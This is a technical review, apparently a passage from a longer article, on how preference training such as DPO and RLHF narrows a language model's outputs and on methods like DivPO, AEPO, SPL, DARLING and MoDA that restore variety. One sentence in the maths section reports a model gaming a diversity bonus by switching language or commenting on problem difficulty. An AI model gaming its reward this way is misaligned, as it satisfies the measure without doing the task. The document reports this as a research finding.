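| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

The paper's headline gain of 74.6% over DPO comes from the 30% setting. Lanchantin and colleagues report a 6.4% drop in average reward, but that percentage depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. The drop in win rate from 84% to 68% is a better guide to the loss of quality. At the 10% setting, DivPO matched DPO's win rate and used only 10% more words. The method therefore lets a team control the trade-off between variety and quality, but most of the extra variety in this test came with a noticeable drop in quality.

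The other two measures of rarity showed a similar trade-off. At a threshold of 20%, word frequency gave almost as many different words as model probability (43.0) and a higher win rate (79%). At looser thresholds, model probability gave more variety for a similar loss.

Lanchantin and colleagues also gave the keywords to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph-long story from each set. With ρ at 30%, the stories written for a title from DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's. This model had no DivPO training, so the test shows only that varied keywords lead to somewhat more varied wording. It doesn't show whether the plots differed.

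### Spending a limited number of labels

DivPO needs a score for every candidate, which is impractical if people do the scoring. *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai and Honda, 2024) introduces AEPO, which generates many responses, picks two before anyone has judged them, and has the annotator compare only those two.

It uses the similarity $u$ between the embeddings of two responses. If $c(y)$ is a response's average similarity to the other candidates, AEPO picks the pair with the highest value of

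$$c(y_1) + c(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

The first two terms favour typical responses. Jinnai and Honda use typicality as a proxy for quality because, in tasks such as translation, the output most similar to the other samples tends to be good. The last term, weighted by λ, favours pairs whose responses differ from each other.

Suppose one response in the pair is a typical secular reply with an average similarity of 0.7. The table shows the formula's value for three possible partners, again with invented numbers.

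| Partner | Average similarity to the candidates | Similarity to the secular reply | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another secular reply | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| A spiritual reply | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| An off-topic reply | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With λ at 0, the annotator compares two near-duplicates. With λ at 1, the pair tests whether the user would like a spiritual reply. With λ at 2, the annotator spends time rejecting an irrelevant reply.

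The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and up to 128 responses per prompt. A reward model supplied the labels in place of people. The main alternative was to label several responses per prompt and keep the best and worst, using fewer prompts to keep the total number of labels the same. The table gives win rates against the untrained model on three datasets, as judged by a second reward model, Eurus.

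| Selection | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| AEPO, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| Best and worst of 128, with 64 times as many labels | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

AEPO beat the other methods at its budget by about two points on two of the three datasets. When scored by a third reward model, PairRM, it led by about one point or less on those two, and on Helpfulness it did slightly worse than picking two responses at random.

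The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from changing λ alone. On AlpacaFarm, AEPO's win rate was 55.3% with λ at 0, which is worse than random selection, and 60.3% with λ at 1. Setting λ to 1 was also two points better when measured with PairRM. The candidates, the labeller and the number of labels were the same, so the difference must come from which two responses were chosen for labelling.

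AEPO's first two terms penalise a rare kind of reply even if it is excellent, whereas DivPO selects such a reply if it scores highly enough on a reward model. A team using AEPO on a contested topic should therefore check that the minority view reaches annotators.

### Agents that act over many steps

Two newer methods apply these ideas to agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions. The training data are records of whole attempts, called trajectories, and a program can usually check whether an attempt succeeded.

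*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents EntroPO, a method for training agents that fix software bugs. Each pair contains one attempt that passes the tests and one that fails. EntroPO adds a reward for entropy, the spread of the policy's probability over different attempts, without changing how pairs are selected. If the reference model is nine times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the best policy under ordinary DPO keeps those 9 to 1 odds. The entropy term raises the odds to a power below 1, so a power of one half would reduce them to 3 to 1.

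The formula also makes wrong solutions more equally likely, but this matters less if the agent makes several attempts and a good checker chooses the best one. Yu and colleagues used such a checker, so their rankings reflect the checker as well as the training. Their 30-billion-parameter model ranked first among open-weight models on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real bugs, and fourth on the related SWE-bench Verified.

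*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes both the data and the objective. The method takes a successful attempt, returns to a point partway through it, and has a stronger model try other actions from there. Each branch runs to the end and counts as a success or a failure. Training then favours successes over failures, as DPO does. For two successful branches, it sets target odds between those of the reference model and 1 to 1, so odds of 9 to 1 again become 3 to 1 at the default setting.

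Ko and colleagues tested the method on a navigation game, a rule-changing puzzle and a simulated shop. The trained model succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 68% for DPO, and found 0.40 distinct successful strategies per attempt, compared with 0.31. The variety also helped the model recover from disruptions. When they replaced one action in a successful attempt at the navigation game, the model still finished the task 75% of the time, compared with 70% for DPO.

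As a baseline, DivPO's selection rule was applied to the same branches, and average success and variety stayed within 0.02 of DPO's. DivPO's large gains on personas and keywords did not carry over to these tasks. One possible reason is that a group of branches may contain only one or two successes, which would leave DivPO little to choose from.

### When varied data helps

In most of these experiments, the aim was a model with more varied outputs. Varied data might also help a model learn what people like, even if users see only one answer. Sun and colleagues argue that varied data helps with this early in alignment, and that high-quality responses matter more later.

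Sun and colleagues took their off-policy data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by many models. In the first round, on-policy data was about 3 times as effective as off-policy data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. To see whether the order mattered, they ran two rounds with all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy data.

| First round → second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
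|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy → off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy → on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy → off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy → on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

They interpret the results as showing two stages. Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, was in the later stage from the start. Zephyr reached it after a round of off-policy data, and Phi-2 never did.

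They also offer a test of which stage a model is in. For each of 2,000 prompts, the test takes two of the model's own responses and two from the off-policy data, and a judge compares each of the first two with each of the second two. If the off-policy responses win more often, the model is in the early stage. Llama-3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The paper's formula for the score has the two sides swapped, but this reading matches its algorithm and conclusions.)

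The test takes few resources to run and mostly predicted which data would work better. It failed once in the DPO runs on these three models. After a round of on-policy data, Zephyr's own responses won 58% of comparisons, yet off-policy data still helped it more. The test also measures only which responses are better, not how varied they are. A simpler reading of its success is that a model should learn from other models' responses as long as they are better than its own.

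Sun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of diversity from that of the responses' source with a third dataset, in which Llama-3 wrote both responses to each prompt. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, higher in quality than UltraFeedback's and, by the paper's measure, less diverse. In the first round of training, they raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data.

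The first result is hard to explain by quality, since the better responses helped less. But variety in the usual sense may not explain it either. The paper measures diversity by the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair, and that gap can reflect length or fluency as well as meaning. Two samples from one model may also be so alike that the labels from PairRM, the small judge used for all the data, are close to guesses. Zephyr would then have had a weaker signal to train on.

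The second result also has more than one explanation. The Llama-3 responses were better, less diverse and new to Zephyr, whereas the second round of UltraFeedback appears to have reused the pairs from the first.

### The quality of the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined response quality directly in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of responses with different ranks. Before this training, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, was 12.7%.

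| Rank of the response that varies | As the chosen response, with the worst rejected | As the rejected response, with the best chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | – |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | – | 36.5% |

Changing the chosen response moved the result by almost 11 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 3. A better chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1–8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8–1.4 points when the chosen responses were held constant.

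The rejected response still has to differ from the chosen one, as the theory in the same paper makes clear. Let $w(y)$ be the share of a prompt's chosen responses that are $y$, and $l(y)$ the share of its rejected ones, and assume that the two sides are drawn independently. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data then prefer $a$ to $b$ with odds of $w(a)\,l(b)$ to $w(b)\,l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's predicted odds match these, which gives

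$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{w(y)}{l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A response that is equally common on the chosen and rejected sides keeps the same weight. One that is twice as common on the chosen side has its weight doubled if β is 1, and multiplied by 1,024 if β is 0.1. Real training stops well before this limit, but the formula shows why best-against-worst selection can reduce variety so much. If the reward model favours secular replies only slightly, they still dominate the chosen side of the data. DivPO counters this by placing rare good replies on the chosen side and common bad ones on the rejected side.

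Pan and colleagues' findings also suggest that DivPO should lose little performance by rejecting a common bad reply instead of the worst one. It loses more by choosing a rare good reply over the best one, because every drop in the chosen response's quality matters. This fits the keyword experiment, where the win rate fell steadily as the threshold loosened.

Pan and colleagues show that when the rejected responses come from the current model and the chosen ones are fixed, DPO with a small β behaves much like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their test, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. A model trained this way largely imitates the chosen responses, so variety among the rejected responses can't make up for a lack of variety among the chosen ones.

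These results concern how well a model learns, and they don't show that variety is unimportant. Pan and colleagues did not compare different levels of variety. Both they and Sun and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which doesn't reward variety because it grades only one answer per prompt. A team that wants varied outputs needs to measure variety separately.

### The risk of filtering by score alone

An obvious way to prioritise quality is to remove every pair where a reward model's ranking contradicts the label. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) studied the effects of this filtering, using an independent reward model to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, the model's ranking matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs, and the exception consisted entirely of code. Some of the mismatches will be the reward model's mistakes, though a second reward model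 gave similar results.

They then combined the five datasets and kept only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model scored highly and above the rejected one. The resulting dataset was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original five, and models trained on it scored slightly better on average across 14 benchmarks. But these models did worse on instruction following and coding, partly because the filter had removed too many information-seeking and reasoning prompts.

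Adding 17,000 maths and coding pairs and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs fixed this. The prompts in the second group had to meet a lower standard. The final dataset, UltraMix, was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. It raised a Llama model's average score from 54.0 to 56.0 and a Qwen model's from 59.6 to 62.1.

This result concerns the variety of prompts. Applied to candidate responses, such a filter would remove the pairs in which people chose a kind of reply that the reward model underrates.

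### A decision rule

If a question has one right answer, developers should select for correctness and not reward answers for being different. For open-ended prompts, they should first compare the model's own responses with those available from other models, as in Sun and colleagues' test. They should use the other models' responses if those are clearly better, and otherwise sample from the model itself, preferably by asking for several different responses at once.

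The next step is to decide which responses are good enough to be chosen. If only one passes, it should be chosen regardless of variety. If several pass, the chosen response should be the rarest kind among them, and the rejected one should be a common bad response rather than the worst. A threshold of 10% is a cautious starting point, because it added some variety in the keyword experiment without lowering the win rate. When people supply the labels and can compare only two responses per prompt, AEPO with λ near 1 is a reasonable way to pick the two.

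Before training, it helps to count how often each kind of response appears on the chosen and rejected sides. Pan and colleagues' formula implies that a kind that appears mostly on the rejected side will become rarer, even if the candidate set contained many good examples of it.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity rises but the win rate falls | The threshold admits mediocre responses | Tighten it or set a minimum standard |
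| The outputs use more different words but fill no more cells | The measure of rarity rewards odd wording | Count kinds of response instead |
| Chosen responses keep getting longer | The measure of rarity favours length | Use the average log-probability per token |
| Judges split almost evenly on many pairs | The responses are too alike, or people disagree | Read some of the pairs to find out which |
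| A good kind of response is nearly always rejected | The reward model underrates it | Have people relabel a sample |
| The chosen responses are varied but the trained model's are not | Training itself narrows the outputs | Change the training objective or the drift penalty |

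## How training on preferences narrows a model's outputs

Suppose a grieving user writes to a model, and 60% of annotators prefer a secular reply while 40% prefer a spiritual one. Even if the candidate replies include both kinds and the preference pairs record the split accurately, the trained model may give the secular reply almost every time, because the usual training objective can amplify a modest majority preference. The data can also narrow a model's outputs if annotators favour ordinary phrasing or if the model learned from too few sources before preference training.

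### How the objective amplifies a majority

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would itself be a policy if it summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

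$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. Training can't change $Z$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and DPO is designed to reach the same policy.

For two responses $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between their rewards is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers $a$. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers $a$, then

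$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A 60–40 split means odds of 1.5. If the reference model is equally likely to write either reply and β is 1, the policy gives the secular reply 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy gives the secular reply 98% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the majority's reply.

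| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Stewart Slocum and colleagues present this analysis in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also think the objective removes harmless variety, such as a choice between two synonyms that people like about equally. The formula only partly supports this. If annotators split exactly 50–50 between the two words, the policy keeps the reference model's odds at any β. But when β is very small, a 51–49 split can remove one of the words.

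Training pushes a model towards the reply most annotators prefer, which may not be the one the reference model writes most often. If the reference model writes a spiritual reply 10% of the time and 60% of annotators prefer one, the best policy at a β of 0.1 writes one about 86% of the time, so training would replace one dominant reply with another.

These figures describe the end point of training, and real runs stop well short of it. Amplifying the majority preference is also sometimes useful. Annotators disagreed about 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues say that much of this is probably random error. When disagreement is random error, a policy that follows the majority cancels out individual mistakes. But the formula treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from a careless annotator or from one who holds a minority view.

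### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. That is easy to misread, because removing the penalty would make things worse. As β approaches zero, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response. The trouble is that one number, β, controls two things, as the penalty's two parts show:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

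The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy produces responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. A developer who raises β to keep more variety also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the policy learns less from the preferences.

Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own weight, α. The two-response odds become

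$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

When α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. If β is 0.1, the reference model gives both answers equal probability and annotators split 60–40, then doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the secular share from 98% to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%. With α at 1, the policy's shares match the annotators' except for a weak pull towards the reference model. If the reference model favoured one answer by 9 to 1, that would multiply the policy's odds for that answer by only 1.25.

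SPL can also train directly on preference pairs, with a small change to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so a long response accumulates many unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1.4, a DPO model's two-sentence stories about a doctor began to contain non-words and fragments of code. SPL keeps the DPO policy's ranking of complete responses and only narrows the gaps between their probabilities.

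The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with β set to 0.1, then scored 16 responses to each of 500 prompts on three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at a higher temperature for all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. For six of the nine, it also beat DPO used with sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens.

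A second experiment tested whether the variety helped models solve maths problems, giving them up to 128 attempts at each. On the hardest school-level problems, SPL's accuracy was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than that of DPO with a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's accuracy with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since a model that usually finds the right method gains little from trying others.

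SPL's proportional setting gives exact proportional representation at the theoretical optimum, but in practice SPL worked best between that setting and the ordinary one. Quality fell at high values of α. Slocum and colleagues attribute this partly to random errors in the labels. Another reason is probably the exponent on the reference model, which gives more weight to every unlikely response, including the bad ones.

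### When annotators prefer the ordinary

Models lose variety even on jokes, stories and other tasks with many equally good answers. The formula should prevent this, because it doesn't change the relative odds of two good responses with equal rewards.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. (This is a different group from the one behind Community Alignment.) They point to psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. In their model, the reward that annotators express is

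$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \kappa \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, and κ is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for typicality. Put this reward into the formula for the best policy, and it becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\kappa/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Training changes the relative odds of two equally useful responses. If the reference model splits 70–30 between them, and κ and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 84–16. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would learn the bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more preference data doesn't remove the bias.

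*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper compared 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The response that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of κ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

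This is good evidence that annotators favour typical text, but its effect on training is hard to judge. Equally correct responses aren't necessarily equally useful, and typical text may simply be clearer. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. It is therefore a mistake to put 0.57 straight into the exponent, which would give 6.7 at a β of 0.1. For responses of 200 tokens, the exponent would be about 1.03. Even an exponent this close to 1 can still matter, because whole responses differ enormously in probability. If one response's tokens are on average 10% more likely than another's, the bias alone would multiply the odds in its favour by about 1.7.

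The team also measured how varied the poems from Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, were after each stage of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Typicality bias in preference data could explain the drop at DPO, but it can't explain the larger drop at supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preference pairs.

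### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed study of where in training variety disappears. They studied Olmo 3, which suits this purpose because its developers released the training data and the model from each stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and removed any reasoning text, so the measurements cover only the final answers.

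The versions belong to three families with the same base model. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct went through the same three stages, but its fine-tuning data came from more sources and contained no reasoning traces. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

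The table shows changes in the mean distance between embeddings, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Family | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that its two teacher models were too similar to provide a wide range of answers to copy. The loss was especially large on prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations on values and contested topics, where variety fell by 78%.

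Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned version, not from the base model. That version had 38% of the base model's variety, and after Instruct's own fine-tuning the figure was 62%. The 38% loss shown for Instruct in the table is therefore a net figure, combining Think's 62% loss with a partial recovery. The recovery may have come from broader data, or from further training on almost any different data.

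DPO then removed more than a third of the variety Instruct had left, compared with about a tenth of what Think had left. The team attributes this difference to Think's chosen and rejected responses already being alike, which left DPO little to push apart. But the two families also used different preference pairs, and the study is observational, with only one run of each family and no test that varied the data while holding everything else fixed. It shows that the same sequence of methods can reduce variety at different stages, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference is due to any one feature of the data.

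The pattern differs between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers given after alignment had the same meaning. Narrowing isn't inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were more varied than the text they were supposed to match. Jain and colleagues sometimes saw functional diversity rise after preference training.

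Olmo 3's outputs narrowed in meaning, though often not in wording. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may occur because the base model repeats itself, which lowers its score. The stories also got better, and a judge preferred Think's and Instruct's to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

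Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, especially in code, as the quality-filtered figures for Instruct showed. On MBPP, a second set of coding problems, a loss of variety among correct answers accounted for 38% of the total loss in Think and Instruct.

The narrowing among correct answers makes voting, or sampling several answers and taking the most common, less useful. On school maths problems, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

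RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this is a weak argument for skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO, because they solved only 50–61% of the school maths problems and a judge liked their stories no better than the base model's. They kept their variety partly because training changed them less. Their training also had no KL penalty, which in theory should allow the most extreme narrowing. The narrowing was probably limited because a pass-or-fail reward gives every correct answer the same score. Models trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those trained on code kept 88%.

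### How much variety is still there

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't restore the lost variety alone. Their evidence is that removing Think's reasoning made its answers less accurate but no more varied. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause of the lost variety, but it tests only one such change.

Verbalized sampling, the method *Verbalized Sampling* is named after, restores some of the lost variety by asking a model for several responses along with the probability of each. With this prompt, the final DPO version of Tülu 3 kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in poems, compared with less than a quarter when asked for one poem at a time. Training had evidently changed the model's default poems more than the range of poems it can write.

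Most of the benefit may come from asking for several responses together. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave jokes requested one at a time a score of 1.83 for variety, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. Adding probabilities helped more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

A developer with access to both the base model and the aligned one can also combine them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* found that ten responses from the base version of Llama-3-8B fell into about eight different kinds, compared with fewer than three for the aligned version. But the base version's average quality score was only 1.28, compared with 7.62 for the aligned one. The paper's method, BACo, switches between the two models word by word, using the base model where many continuations are plausible. On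 a combined measure of quality and variety, it did 21.3% better than the best earlier method that needs no training.

### Rewarding variety during training

These methods leave the model's default behaviour narrow. DARLING, which Jain and colleagues adapted for their experiments, changes this by rewarding variety as well as quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built it on GRPO in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. A classifier identifies which responses to a prompt mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it.

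To see why this prevents collapse, suppose a secular reply scores 9 for quality and a spiritual one 6. Under ordinary GRPO, the secular reply always has the advantage. Under DARLING, if a share $s$ of the replies is secular, a secular reply earns about $9(1-s)$ and a spiritual one about $6s$. The two rewards are equal when $s$ is 60%. Training favours secular replies below that share and spiritual ones above it, so the balance reflects the quality scores. The method needs a quality scale on which zero means worthless, because if both replies scored below zero, multiplying by diversity would penalise the rarer one more.

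The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table gives win rates on general instructions (AlpacaEval) and creative writing (Arena-Hard), and the number of distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model and method | General instructions | Creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
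| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without rescaled rewards | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING kept or increased the variety that GRPO removed, and its quality was also higher. Some of the quality gain arises because DARLING also drops a step in which GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. Plain GRPO without that step gets almost the same score for creative writing. Dropping the step doesn't explain the gain in variety, but the classifier in DARLING's reward learned from the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses for grading, so the model trained on something close to the test. On a set of hard prompts, the 8B model did slightly worse with DARLING (31.1%) than with GRPO (33.9%), a difference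 within the margin of error.

Maths gives a cleaner test because a program checks the answers. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, DARLING solved 26.9% of competition problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. Given 128 attempts, DARLING solved 61.0% and GRPO 53.4%. A version that rewarded unusual wording did slightly worse than GRPO at the first attempt. The model had learned to get the bonus by switching language or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

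MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, has the same model answer each training prompt six times, under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions. Each response earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. It gets the bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold, which is set for each prompt somewhat above the lowest score among five responses from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length, language switching and mentions of the role.

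When using the model, developers include the role instructions if they want several different answers and leave them out if they want only one. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The variety columns give the mean distance between embeddings with the role instructions, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests without them.

| Method | Variety on open-ended chat | Variety on four kinds of task | Accuracy |
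|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.132 | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its own prompts | 0.185 | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 0.203 | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.419 | 73.2% |

The abstract's 10.3% gain in capability is in percentage points. Training accounts for much of MoDA's variety, which was 77% higher than when the team gave the untrained model the role instructions. The threshold also mattered, since a version that rewarded only diversity produced the most varied responses but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles.

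MoDA's gains were uneven. Its variety score rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 when the task was to propose a scientific paper based on earlier ones, but from 0.136 to 0.909 on open-ended chat with reasoning switched on. A score of 0.909 is suspiciously high, because answers to the same question should have something in common. With reasoning on, the quality score on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 to 3.39. For open-ended chat, the paper reports accuracy on the general tests instead of response quality, so its main figures don't show whether the varied replies were good.

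One of the paper's examples suggests that the variety can be shallow. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. MoDA named six different books, but four had "night" in the title.

The ranking of the methods also varies between studies. DARLING clearly beat DivPO in Li and colleagues' tests, but in the tests in *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO had higher accuracy and produced more variety on open-ended chat. The two studies used different models, prompts and reward models. Together, they are better evidence that rewarding variety during training works than that any one method is best.

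### What diverse preference data can do alone

Diverse preference data can teach a reward model that many people like spiritual replies, but the policy won't necessarily write them in proportion. At a β of 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces a 60–40 mix only if the preference pairs split about 51–49. No team can control its data that finely, and collecting more pairs with the same 60–40 split only makes the estimate of the majority more precise.

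Training on equal numbers of preference pairs favouring spiritual and secular replies doesn't produce an even mix of the two. Both kinds of reply would have equal rewards, so the policy would keep the reference model's odds. If the reference model writes spiritual replies 2% of the time and secular ones otherwise, the trained model will too. A team can raise the share of rare replies by choosing pairs that favour them, as DivPO does, but those pairs no longer represent what annotators prefer on average.

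Diverse data is much more useful when the prompt shows which response the user wants. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a grieving user mentions their church and 95% of annotators prefer a spiritual reply to that prompt, amplifying this majority does little harm. A model that has learned from both kinds of reply can give each user a suitable one. Varied candidates may also include a reply that can be read either way and that most people in both groups accept. A policy that always gave that reply would have little variety but might serve users well.

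For prompts that give no such clue, a team that wants several views in the output has to change the training objective, reward variety directly, or ask the model for several responses when using it. The team should also measure variety before preference training starts. In Think and Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning had already removed more than half of the variety by then, so better preference pairs could not have prevented that loss.

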